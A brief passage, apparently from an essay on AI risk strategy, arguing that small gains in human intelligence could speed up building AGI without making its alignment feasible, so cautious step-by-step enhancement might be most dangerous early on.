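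The test also does not show how large an increase would be needed. Suppose aligning AGI takes much more ability than building it, and humanity is now close to being able to build it. A small increase would then bring AGI sooner without making alignment possible, while a large one might make the world safer. Medical caution favors raising intelligence a little at a time, but on this assumption the early steps would be the most dangerous for everyone else.
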